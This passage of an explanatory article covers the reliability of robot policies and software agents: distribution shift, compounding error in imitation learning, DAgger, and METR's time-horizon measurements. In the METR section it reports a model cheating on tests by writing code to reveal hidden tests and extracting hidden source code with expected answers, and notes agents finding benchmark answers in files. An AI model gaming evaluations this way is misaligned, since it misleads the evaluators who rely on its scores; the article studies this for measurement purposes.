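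### Changes in the middle of a task

A policy's score on a change made before a run doesn't predict how well it will perform when the same kind of change happens during the run. LingBot-VA succeeded 57% of the time when the destination was in a new place from the start, but 29% of the time when the destination moved during the run. When the camera changed, it succeeded 6% of the time if the change came before the run and 61% if it came during the run, perhaps because the arm had already done part of the work by then.

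To cope with a moved object, a policy has to use the images that arrive after the move. The developers of LIBERO-Pro2.0 tested this by freezing the camera picture for a short period, beginning just before the disturbance. They then compared what fresh images were worth with a disturbance (S₁) and without one (S₀):

G = (S₁,live − S₁,frozen) − (S₀,live − S₀,frozen)

Fresh images raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 51.5 percentage points in undisturbed runs. When the target moved during the run, they raised it by 5.4 points, from zero to 5.4%. The difference, G, is therefore about −46. A negative value is partly unavoidable here, because a policy that nearly always fails has little success to lose when its images are frozen. Still, the fresh images showed where the target had moved, and the policy usually failed to reach it.

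Many policies plan a batch of movements and carry them all out before taking a new observation. Taking observations more often did not solve the problem. Across five kinds of disturbance, average success was 21.6% when policies carried out the whole batch first, 24.1% when they took a new observation halfway through, and 19.2% when they took one after each eighth of the batch.

Pausing the arm after the disturbance helped much more. It raised π0.5's success rate from 73.8% to 92.7%, almost its undisturbed score, and brought three of the four other policies tested to within four points of their undisturbed scores, but OpenVLA-OFT got worse. Some disturbances, such as delays and blocked views, are temporary, so much of the loss may come from acting before they have passed. But the testers knew when to pause the arm, whereas a robot in someone's kitchen would have to notice the disturbance itself.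 Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered the success rates of all five policies by 17 to 41 points, which makes sense because those movements were suited to the undisturbed scene.

Two changes together can do far more harm than either alone. The robot control model π0.5 succeeded about 66% of the time after a disturbance that forced it to recover, and 94% of the time when the tester restated the instruction during the run. With both changes, it succeeded only 17.5% of the time, compared with the about 62% expected if the two kinds of failure were independent.

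Another pair of changes, both static, reduced the success rates of all five policies to between 9% and 13%, although each policy succeeded in at least 69% of runs with either change alone. This result needs some caution because the combination may have made most of the eight tasks close to impossible for any policy. Five quite different policies all scored close to 12.5%, the rate for completing one task in eight.

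### Software agents

The websites and databases that software agents use change their formats, and people phrase the same request in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such changes lowered the performance of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, code or files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept the other 26.

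Their twelve metrics fall into four groups. Four cover consistency, or whether repeated runs of a task have the same result, use similar actions in a similar order and cost about the same. Three cover robustness to changed conditions. Three cover predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Two cover safety by counting broken rules and rating the harm.

The robustness metrics are ratios:

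R = min(accuracy under the change ÷ baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that normally completes 80 of 100 tasks, but only 68 when the requests are reworded, has a ratio of 0.85. The ratio measures only the share of its normal performance that an agent keeps, so a weak agent can still have a high ratio. The least accurate agent in the study, with an accuracy of 16.7%, has a perfect ratio for tool faults.

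Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives every agent's scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. The table summarises the three ratios for the 15 agents.

| Change | Example | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | A web search times out | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Renamed or reformatted fields | "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded request | Typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

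The same ratio for the 17 robot policies under static shifts ranges from 0.52 to 0.73. The software agents faced much milder changes, so this comparison is not evidence that they are more robust.

The test of tool faults was especially mild. The program injected a fault into 20% of calls, but then retried the failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore remain after all three retries, affecting about 2% of all calls. In a task with 20 calls, the agent would have had roughly a one in three chance of meeting at least one such fault. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents face in use, and that they left out, among other things, changes to database structure and new versions of an interface.

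Agents cope better with broken tools than with casually worded requests. Rewording cost most recent models little performance on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because the airline system in τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On the open web, a slight misreading can start a different search, which each later step then builds on.

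Some of the loss may also come from details dropped in the rewording. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the new versions and was instructed to keep every detail, and an automatic filter removed stray formatting and very short texts. GAIA requires an exact answer, so if a paraphrase left out a detail about the answer's format, the agent could have been marked wrong for that reason.

### Variation when nothing changes

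Agents also give different results when the request, the tools and the data stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and switched off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. They measured a task's outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 when all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 when one run differs, and 0.04 when they split three to two.

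The agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.71 if one run differed from the others on about 45% of its tasks and all runs agreed on the rest. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model robustness scores of 0.95 and 0.97 on the two benchmarks, but consistency scores of only 0.61 and 0.84. Consistency also counts actions and costs. Someone who sees the model fail on a reworded request can't tell from one run whether the wording was to blame, because the model might also have failed on a second attempt at the original.

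After each task, the agent rated its own chance of being right from 0 to 100. Calibration, which is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, ranges from 0.36 to 0.93, and recent models do much better. Discrimination, which is the chance that an agent rated a success higher than a failure, ranges from only 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that rates its chance at 70% on every task and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help its owner decide which results to check.

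Figures from the study's first version may be unreliable because its consistency formula wrongly gave zero to every task on which the five runs did not all give the same result. Some agents could also find the GAIA answers in a file in their working folder or in public copies of the benchmark. Princeton University corrected the formula and blocked access to the answers before publishing the final results.

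Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rising accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness was already close to its maximum for many agents, which limited how much the average could rise. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so reliability and accuracy are related to some extent. The results for consistency and discrimination support the conclusion better than the overall score does, because both had plenty of room to improve and mostly didn't.

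### Training on more varied conditions

An obvious remedy is to vary the conditions during training. In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new set of conditions ξ for each training run, such as the lighting, the colour of the table, the camera's position and the friction of the cup. The algorithm then looks for the policy π with the highest average return G over all the draws:

maximise E_ξ[G(π, ξ)]

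If the colour of the table changes from run to run, the policy can't use it as a shortcut. Designers hope that a real kitchen will then look like just another variation. The method can't be relied on for conditions that the designer didn't think to vary, or for values far outside the chosen range. Another possible drawback is that a policy that has to work at every level of friction may grip more cautiously than one trained for a single known level.

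LIBERO-Pro2.0 trained π0.5 further on demonstrations that included five kinds of shift, with only ten recordings for each of eight tasks. The model's average success rate on other tasks under the same kinds of shift rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

About 15 of the 22 points gained came from tests with obstacles, where success rose from 20% to 96%. With changed camera calibration, success rose only from 8% to 21%. The developers suggest that extra training carries over best when the constraints of the task stay the same. A policy can learn to go around an obstacle and do so in a new task, whereas a changed camera requires it to relearn how images relate to movements.

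Their test used the same five kinds of shift as the training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other kinds. Results for another pair of policies in the benchmark suggest it may not. OpenVLA-OFT+ had extra training on data from LIBERO-Plus, while a related model trained on the four original suites did not. They averaged 59.2% and 59.3% respectively under LIBERO-Pro2.0's static shifts, so the broader data brought no measurable benefit on changes designed by other people.

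Changing the training conditions sometimes lowers performance only slightly. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's harness (its instructions, tools and control code) without changing the model. The system examines records of failed runs, edits the harness, and tests each promising edit on separate tasks. On GAIA2, a benchmark whose tasks take place in simulated worlds called universes, the default agent scored 51.5%. A harness tuned on the usual training universe scored between 58.6% and 60.7%, and one tuned on a different universe scored 57.4%. Tuning on the different universe therefore still gained 5.9 points, compared with 7 to 9 for the usual one. A likely reason is that many of the edits fixed general faults, such as a buggy tool or a badly described option, which would cause trouble in any universe.

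### Robustness to one change and not another

A harness that carries over to a new universe might still fail if the company that runs the database renamed its fields. Wibowo and colleagues warn about such cases, and they tested the warning with three standard learning algorithms in a small grid world, where they could change one part of the loop without changing the rest. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which part they changed, and none was best throughout. They cite RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark for changes in appearance, lighting and camera view, which produced a similar result even though all its changes were broadly visual.

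They also looked at which changes other researchers had tested, and none of the studies they selected changed how the sensors measure the world or how the hardware carries out the policy. A claim of general robustness based on those studies could therefore miss a serious weakness. In LIBERO-Pro2.0, a changed camera alone lowered π0.5's score from 93% to 0%.

If an agent keeps learning after conditions change, evaluators also need to measure its recovery. Two robots might both fall from 90% to 50% success when their owner rearranges the kitchen, but one is back at 85% after 20 attempts while the other is still at 50% after 200. A test that stops right after the change would give them the same score. Wibowo and colleagues therefore report the immediate loss separately from a shift adaptation score, which combines performance before and after the change, final performance, recovery time and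 the amount of performance regained.

A combined score might be about the same for a fast but partial recovery as for a slow but complete one. It also has little to measure in a robot whose policy is fixed before delivery, because such a robot can correct a bad reach but will make the same mistake again unless someone retrains it.

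## How an agent's own errors take it into unfamiliar situations

A robot's own mistakes can take it into an unfamiliar situation even if nothing around it has changed. Suppose it learned to carry tea by copying recordings of a person who always held the cup level. Halfway to the table, it tilts the cup by five degrees. None of the recordings show a tilted cup, so its next movement is partly a guess and is more likely to be wrong than the last one. The tilt grows to ten degrees, then twenty, and the tea spills.

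Researchers call this compounding error. Unlike the problem of a misleading cue such as the brake light, it can occur even when the policy has learned the right rule for every situation the demonstrator met, because the policy may have no rule for the situations its own errors create.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound on how much harm this can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let e be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the T steps. This error rate applies only to situations that the expert reaches, which are the ones a test on held-out recordings would cover. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the step is wasted. The bound follows from comparing an expert and an imitator that start the same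 task together and are affected by the same chance events.

1. As long as the imitator chooses the same actions as the expert, the two stay in the same situation, and the error rate e applies.
2. The chance that they part at some point is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Te.
3. Once they have parted, e gives no information about the imitator. It may waste every remaining step, at a cost of at most T.
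4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Te × T = T²e.

Suppose a task has 100 steps (T = 100) and the imitator matches the expert 99.9% of the time (e = 0.001). The chance that it ever departs from the expert's path is at most 0.1, and it can then lose up to 100 steps, so its expected loss is at most 10 steps. If each mistake wasted only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the first figure to 40 and the second to 0.2.

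Some tasks reach the bound. Because e is an average over all steps, all of the error may fall on the first one. An imitator that goes wrong on the first step 10% of the time, and nowhere else on the expert's path, has an e of 0.001. If a wrong first step ruins the task, the imitator loses 10 steps on average. If the errors are instead spread evenly and each one ruins everything after it, the average loss is about 4.9 steps, which is still nearly fifty times the linear figure.

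The result is pessimistic because the derivation assumes little. It requires only an upper limit on the penalty for each step and the imitator's true error rate in the expert's situations, which may be higher than its error rate on the training recordings. It makes no assumption about whether the imitator can recover from an error. It also counts every departure from the expert's action as an error, although another action might have worked just as well.

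### Training on the learner's own mistakes

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a human driver. The track floats in space, and the program kept falling off however many laps the human drove. The laps were nearly identical, so they didn't show how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., a program trained in the same way often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert it copied always jumped well before reaching them.

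Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and an engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and the computer records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The engineer adds these examples to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
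5. The engineer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

In this simple version, the expert doesn't take control in later rounds, so the cup keeps tilting and the expert labels every stage. In another version, the expert takes control some of the time in the early rounds. Mario got slightly further with this version, possibly because the early data contained fewer pictures of him stuck in one place.

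A second bound shows why the method helps. Let e now be the policy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the expert performs all T steps in the first run. In the next run the policy performs the first step and the expert performs the rest, then the policy performs the first two, and so on until it performs them all. Each new run replaces one more of the expert's actions with one of the policy's. That action is wrong with probability e on average, and a wrong action adds at most u, so the T replacements together add at most uTe to the average total cost.

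If the expert needs one extra step to correct a tilted cup, u is 1 and the bound for the 100-step task is 0.1. If the expert needs five, the bound is 0.5. If the cup breaks, even the expert fails the remaining steps, so u can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again. DAgger can teach a policy to recover only from mistakes that can be corrected.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies comes close to this bound. In their guarantee, e is the error rate of the best single policy on all the situations collected. That rate may well be above 0.001, because the policy must handle tilted cups as well as level ones. The guarantee also requires the training loss to be strongly convex, a mathematical condition that deep networks generally don't meet.

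In the kart game, DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen. Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 images at five per second, so fifteen rounds required about 15,000 labels, which would take a person 50 minutes at driving speed. Mario required 5,000 labels a round for 20 rounds, but there the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. No such program is available to label a household robot's data. The proof is also much less encouraging about expert time than the kart results, because with only a few runs per round, the number of rounds it requires grows with the square of uT.

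DAgger has less to correct when a policy's actions have little effect on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested it on handwriting recognition, where the program read a word letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. An error could affect later answers only through that clue, and DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

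The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) start from the number of complete demonstrations, n, and ask how likely the imitator is to depart from the expert at least once in a run. If that probability is ρ, and the total score for a run lies between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most Rρ. Ross and Bagnell's argument amounts to bounding ρ by Te and setting R to T.

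Foster and colleagues bound ρ directly, for policies trained with the logarithmic loss. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Added up over a demonstration, it measures how probable the policy made the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits entire runs and not just separate steps. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected loss is then at most

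8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies that the learner can choose from.

The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a robot chooses among a million policies and scores 1 for delivering the cup and 0 otherwise. With 1,400 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound on the loss is 0.1, whether the task takes 10 steps or 1,000. If every step can score up to 1, R equals T and the bound on the loss grows linearly with the number of steps.

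The guarantee has conditions that a robot copying a person may not meet. The policies the learner can choose from must include the expert's. The dependence on task length can return if even the best available policy makes errors at a fixed rate per step, or if the learner uses a separate policy for each step, because the number of candidate policies, |Π|, then grows with the length of the task. If the expert acts partly at random, as people do, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² when every step is scored.

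Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run in either task. It did grow in a third task, which required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert. In every test, the imitator's network had the same design as the expert's, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly.

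They also prove that, under their conditions, no method of consulting the expert during training can improve on plain imitation for every set of policies. DAgger can still help in some cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger needs only a few runs to learn the correction, while a learner restricted to recordings has to learn the difficult first action.

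### When the actions are continuous

A robot arm sets joint angles and speeds, which can take any value in a range. The theory is much less favourable for such actions than for choices from a fixed list. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when both the expert and the physical system are well behaved. In their construction, disturbances die out both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. Yet for any smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings alone, the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor proportional to 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The value of 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

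Suppose the cup is one millimetre off the demonstrated path. If the robot's reaction removes 5% of the deviation at each step, 0.006 millimetres remain after 100 steps, but if it adds 5%, the cup ends up 13 centimetres off. Recordings that stay very close to the path may not contain enough information to show which reaction the robot has learned.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's reactions keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other, and the recordings are not enough to determine which system the robot is in. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both, but would copy the expert poorly. A smooth policy that copies the expert well therefore destabilises one of the two systems.

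This is compatible with the result of Foster and colleagues, because their bound is useful only if the imitator can often match the expert's actions exactly throughout a run. That is possible when the actions are words or button presses. But when the expert turns a joint by 30 degrees, the imitator may turn it by 30.01, which counts as a departure. Over a whole run, ρ is then practically 1, and the bound Rρ allows the worst possible score. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, even for a simple kind of function, n examples can bring the learner within about 1/n of the right value while its chance of matching that value exactly stays at zero. Rounding the actions to a grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could compound.

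The exponential result is a worst case. The walking figure also had continuous actions, and its imitator did no worse on longer runs, so continuous actions don't always make errors compound.

Better data can remove the worst case, but a better learning algorithm can't if it uses only the recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if the expert's reactions keep the system steady and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system is unstable when left alone, like a broom balanced on a hand, there are cases that no method can learn from ordinary demonstrations, whatever kind of policy it uses.

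The form of the policy also matters. Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they carry out several movements between observations. With chunks of eight, a 100-step task takes 13 decisions instead of 100. A policy that overreacts to its own deviations then has fewer chances to do so, and in a stable system the deviations shrink between decisions. Because of the exponential result, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and more varied data instead of new learning algorithms.

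Simchowitz and colleagues simulated the difficult system from their proof. Plain imitation built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, did better, and it improved further when it executed actions in chunks of four or eight. Random movements, and no movement at all, eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, partly because the test measured drift in a direction in which the expert never moved. A robot that stands still can therefore have a small error without being able to do the task. The simulation supports the explanation of why chunking helps, but it doesn't show how much chunking helps a physical robot.

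Chunking also prevents the robot from responding to a cup that moves while a chunk is under way. However, shorter chunks did not consistently improve results in the LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests with disturbances.

### Practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has tested a method called Recap that lets robots learn from their own attempts as well as from corrections. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a vision-language-action model that controls two arms. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over remotely when the robot goes wrong. These takeovers are a variant of DAgger in which the expert steers the robot out of trouble instead of labelling every situation.

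A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. The software uses these predictions to calculate an action's advantage, or how much better things went than predicted. Suppose the network predicts 60 more steps and, ten steps later, predicts 45. The robot has made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten, so the advantage is +5. If it instead knocks the cup over and the prediction rises to 80 over those ten steps, the advantage is −30. The software marks an action as positive if its advantage passes a threshold and negative if it doesn't, but always marks human corrections as positive. It then retrains the policy with this mark as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the software sets the input to "positive". Failed attempts stay in the training data as examples of what to avoid.

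Amin and colleagues compared the resulting model with the same model trained on demonstrations of each task but not on its own attempts. On making espresso and folding varied laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. Three experiments, each with two rounds of collecting data and retraining, show how much practice this took.

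| Task | Attempts per round | Human corrections | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, on four robots | None | Over 90% success; successes per hour up 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 alone, 360 with an operator | Yes | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; successes per hour doubled |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 | None | 97% success |

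The last experiment comes closest to testing whether practice can remove a particular mistake. The testers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the original policy fold it wrongly, and the robot learned to avoid the error without new demonstrations. But the testers always used the same shirt in the same starting position, so the 97% doesn't show how the robot would handle other clothes.

The data alone don't explain the gains. Amin and colleagues trained on the same data with two standard reinforcement learning methods, and both had far fewer successes per hour than Recap. One had a reasonable success rate but worked slowly.

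It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from less compounding error. A robot can complete more tasks per hour just by moving faster, and most of the remaining failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations also report how often a robot recovers from failure and how often a person has to intervene. Comparing recovery rates before and after training would address the question directly, but Amin and colleagues measured success and successes per hour instead.

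Recap needs far fewer labels than DAgger. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so a 200-second attempt at folding a shirt contains up to 10,000 commands. DAgger would need an expert to give the right action throughout the attempt, whereas Recap needs only a verdict at the end. People still have to supply those verdicts, set up each new attempt and, for some tasks, make corrections. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would be enough, because taking over disrupts the attempt, operators vary in quality, and corrections do little to make a robot faster. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find by itself.

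After training, one robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. The company's own demonstrations are less informative than the controlled comparisons because they include no matching run of the earlier model. The engineers collected a batch of attempts, retrained the policy and redeployed it, rather than having the robots learn continuously. *Physical AI* points out that this leaves time to check each new version on the robot before the next round.

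## How success rates fall as tasks get longer

An agent that almost never makes a mistake will still fail most tasks if they are long enough, unless it can correct its mistakes. Suppose it carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy, whatever happened on earlier steps, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. Setting pᵗ equal to a required success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task it can complete at that rate:

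t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising the per-step success rate, p, from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest manageable task about ten times as long, though the gain would look minor on a test of single steps. When errors are rare, −ln(p) almost equals the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the manageable length.

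The formula leaves out recovery. If a robot with 99% step accuracy straightens nine out of every ten cups it tilts before the tea spills, it gets as far as a robot with 99.9% accuracy that never corrects its mistakes. The formula also treats every step as equally hard. Scoring each step separately can show whether p stays constant during a run, but most evidence on long tasks shows only whether the agent finished.

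### How METR measures a time horizon

Software tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the ingredients:

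1. **Tasks.** The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. **Human times.** Professionals make about four attempts at a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's value instead.
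3. **Runs.** The agent attempts each task several times without help.
4. **Curve.** METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.

The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so if β is 1, they halve every time the length doubles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, came close to this. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one, was 15 minutes.

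A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had little background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours, and someone familiar with the project might need less. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another.

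Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for an agent quite well over the whole suite, but poorly for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, which are all about equally difficult. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A curve with a flat stretch there predicted results on held-out tasks better than the type of curve METR uses. Nguyen and Fithian add that longer tasks, if anyone can build them, could produce other flat or steep stretches.

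### The latest readings

METR's original paper reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A dashboard by Dror Poleg, which draws on METR's results up to April 2026, gives METR's doubling time as about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The estimated horizon is 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

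That last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. The best models also complete nearly all the tasks, so there are few failures to help estimate the task length at which success drops to 50%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

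METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In some runs the model cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, its intermediate submissions included code to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and warned that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated the runs with cheating.

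How testers score cheating can change an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose an agent solves 40% of eight-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 30% and fails the other 30%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if testers discard the runs with cheating. Its 50% horizon is therefore below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two.

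METR has since added other tests. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). On 20 November it published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

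Results from ordinary work also suggest that the benchmark's horizons are too long for many jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

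Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work to how benchmark tasks are chosen. A program must be able to score them, and such tasks are tidier than most real work. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's extrapolated trend. OpenAI's figures cover one company and only a few months, so they are better evidence about the current gap than about how it will change.

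### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

Many jobs need a success rate well above 50%. The length of task that an agent can complete 80% or 99% of the time depends on the shape of the curve of success rate against task length, and researchers disagree about that shape.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is the same however far the agent has got. The success rate is then

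P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the pᵗ formula with minutes in place of steps, and the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close enough to 0.32 given how noisy the data were. Ord thought the hazard might be constant because long tasks are chains of subtasks in which a single failure ruins the whole task, which would mean that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

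Claude Opus 4.5 fitted this pattern badly. METR estimated its 50% horizon on the original task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was only 27 minutes.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

P(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1), so it falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 0.6, the hazard after 100 minutes is about a sixth of what it was after one minute. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This suggests that an agent that has got through the beginning of a task has probably understood it and is less likely to fail later. Hamilton's result persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard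 Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 45 minutes | 16 seconds | 20% |
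| METR's curve, β = 1 | 75 minutes | 3 minutes | 20% |

The last two curves give about the same success rate for the 20-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than ten. METR's data aren't enough to show which curve is better. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fit seven models better and METR's curve fit seven better. The curves differ most on very easy tasks, but he estimates that a test there would need more than 10,000 tasks. Ord concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

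Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a low value of k, closer to that of humans, because of the large gap between its two horizons. But Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord suspects the mismatch is due to noise, since there isn't much data on any single model.

### How a mixture of tasks can look like a falling hazard

A curve can flatten out even if the hazard doesn't fall during a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

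| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

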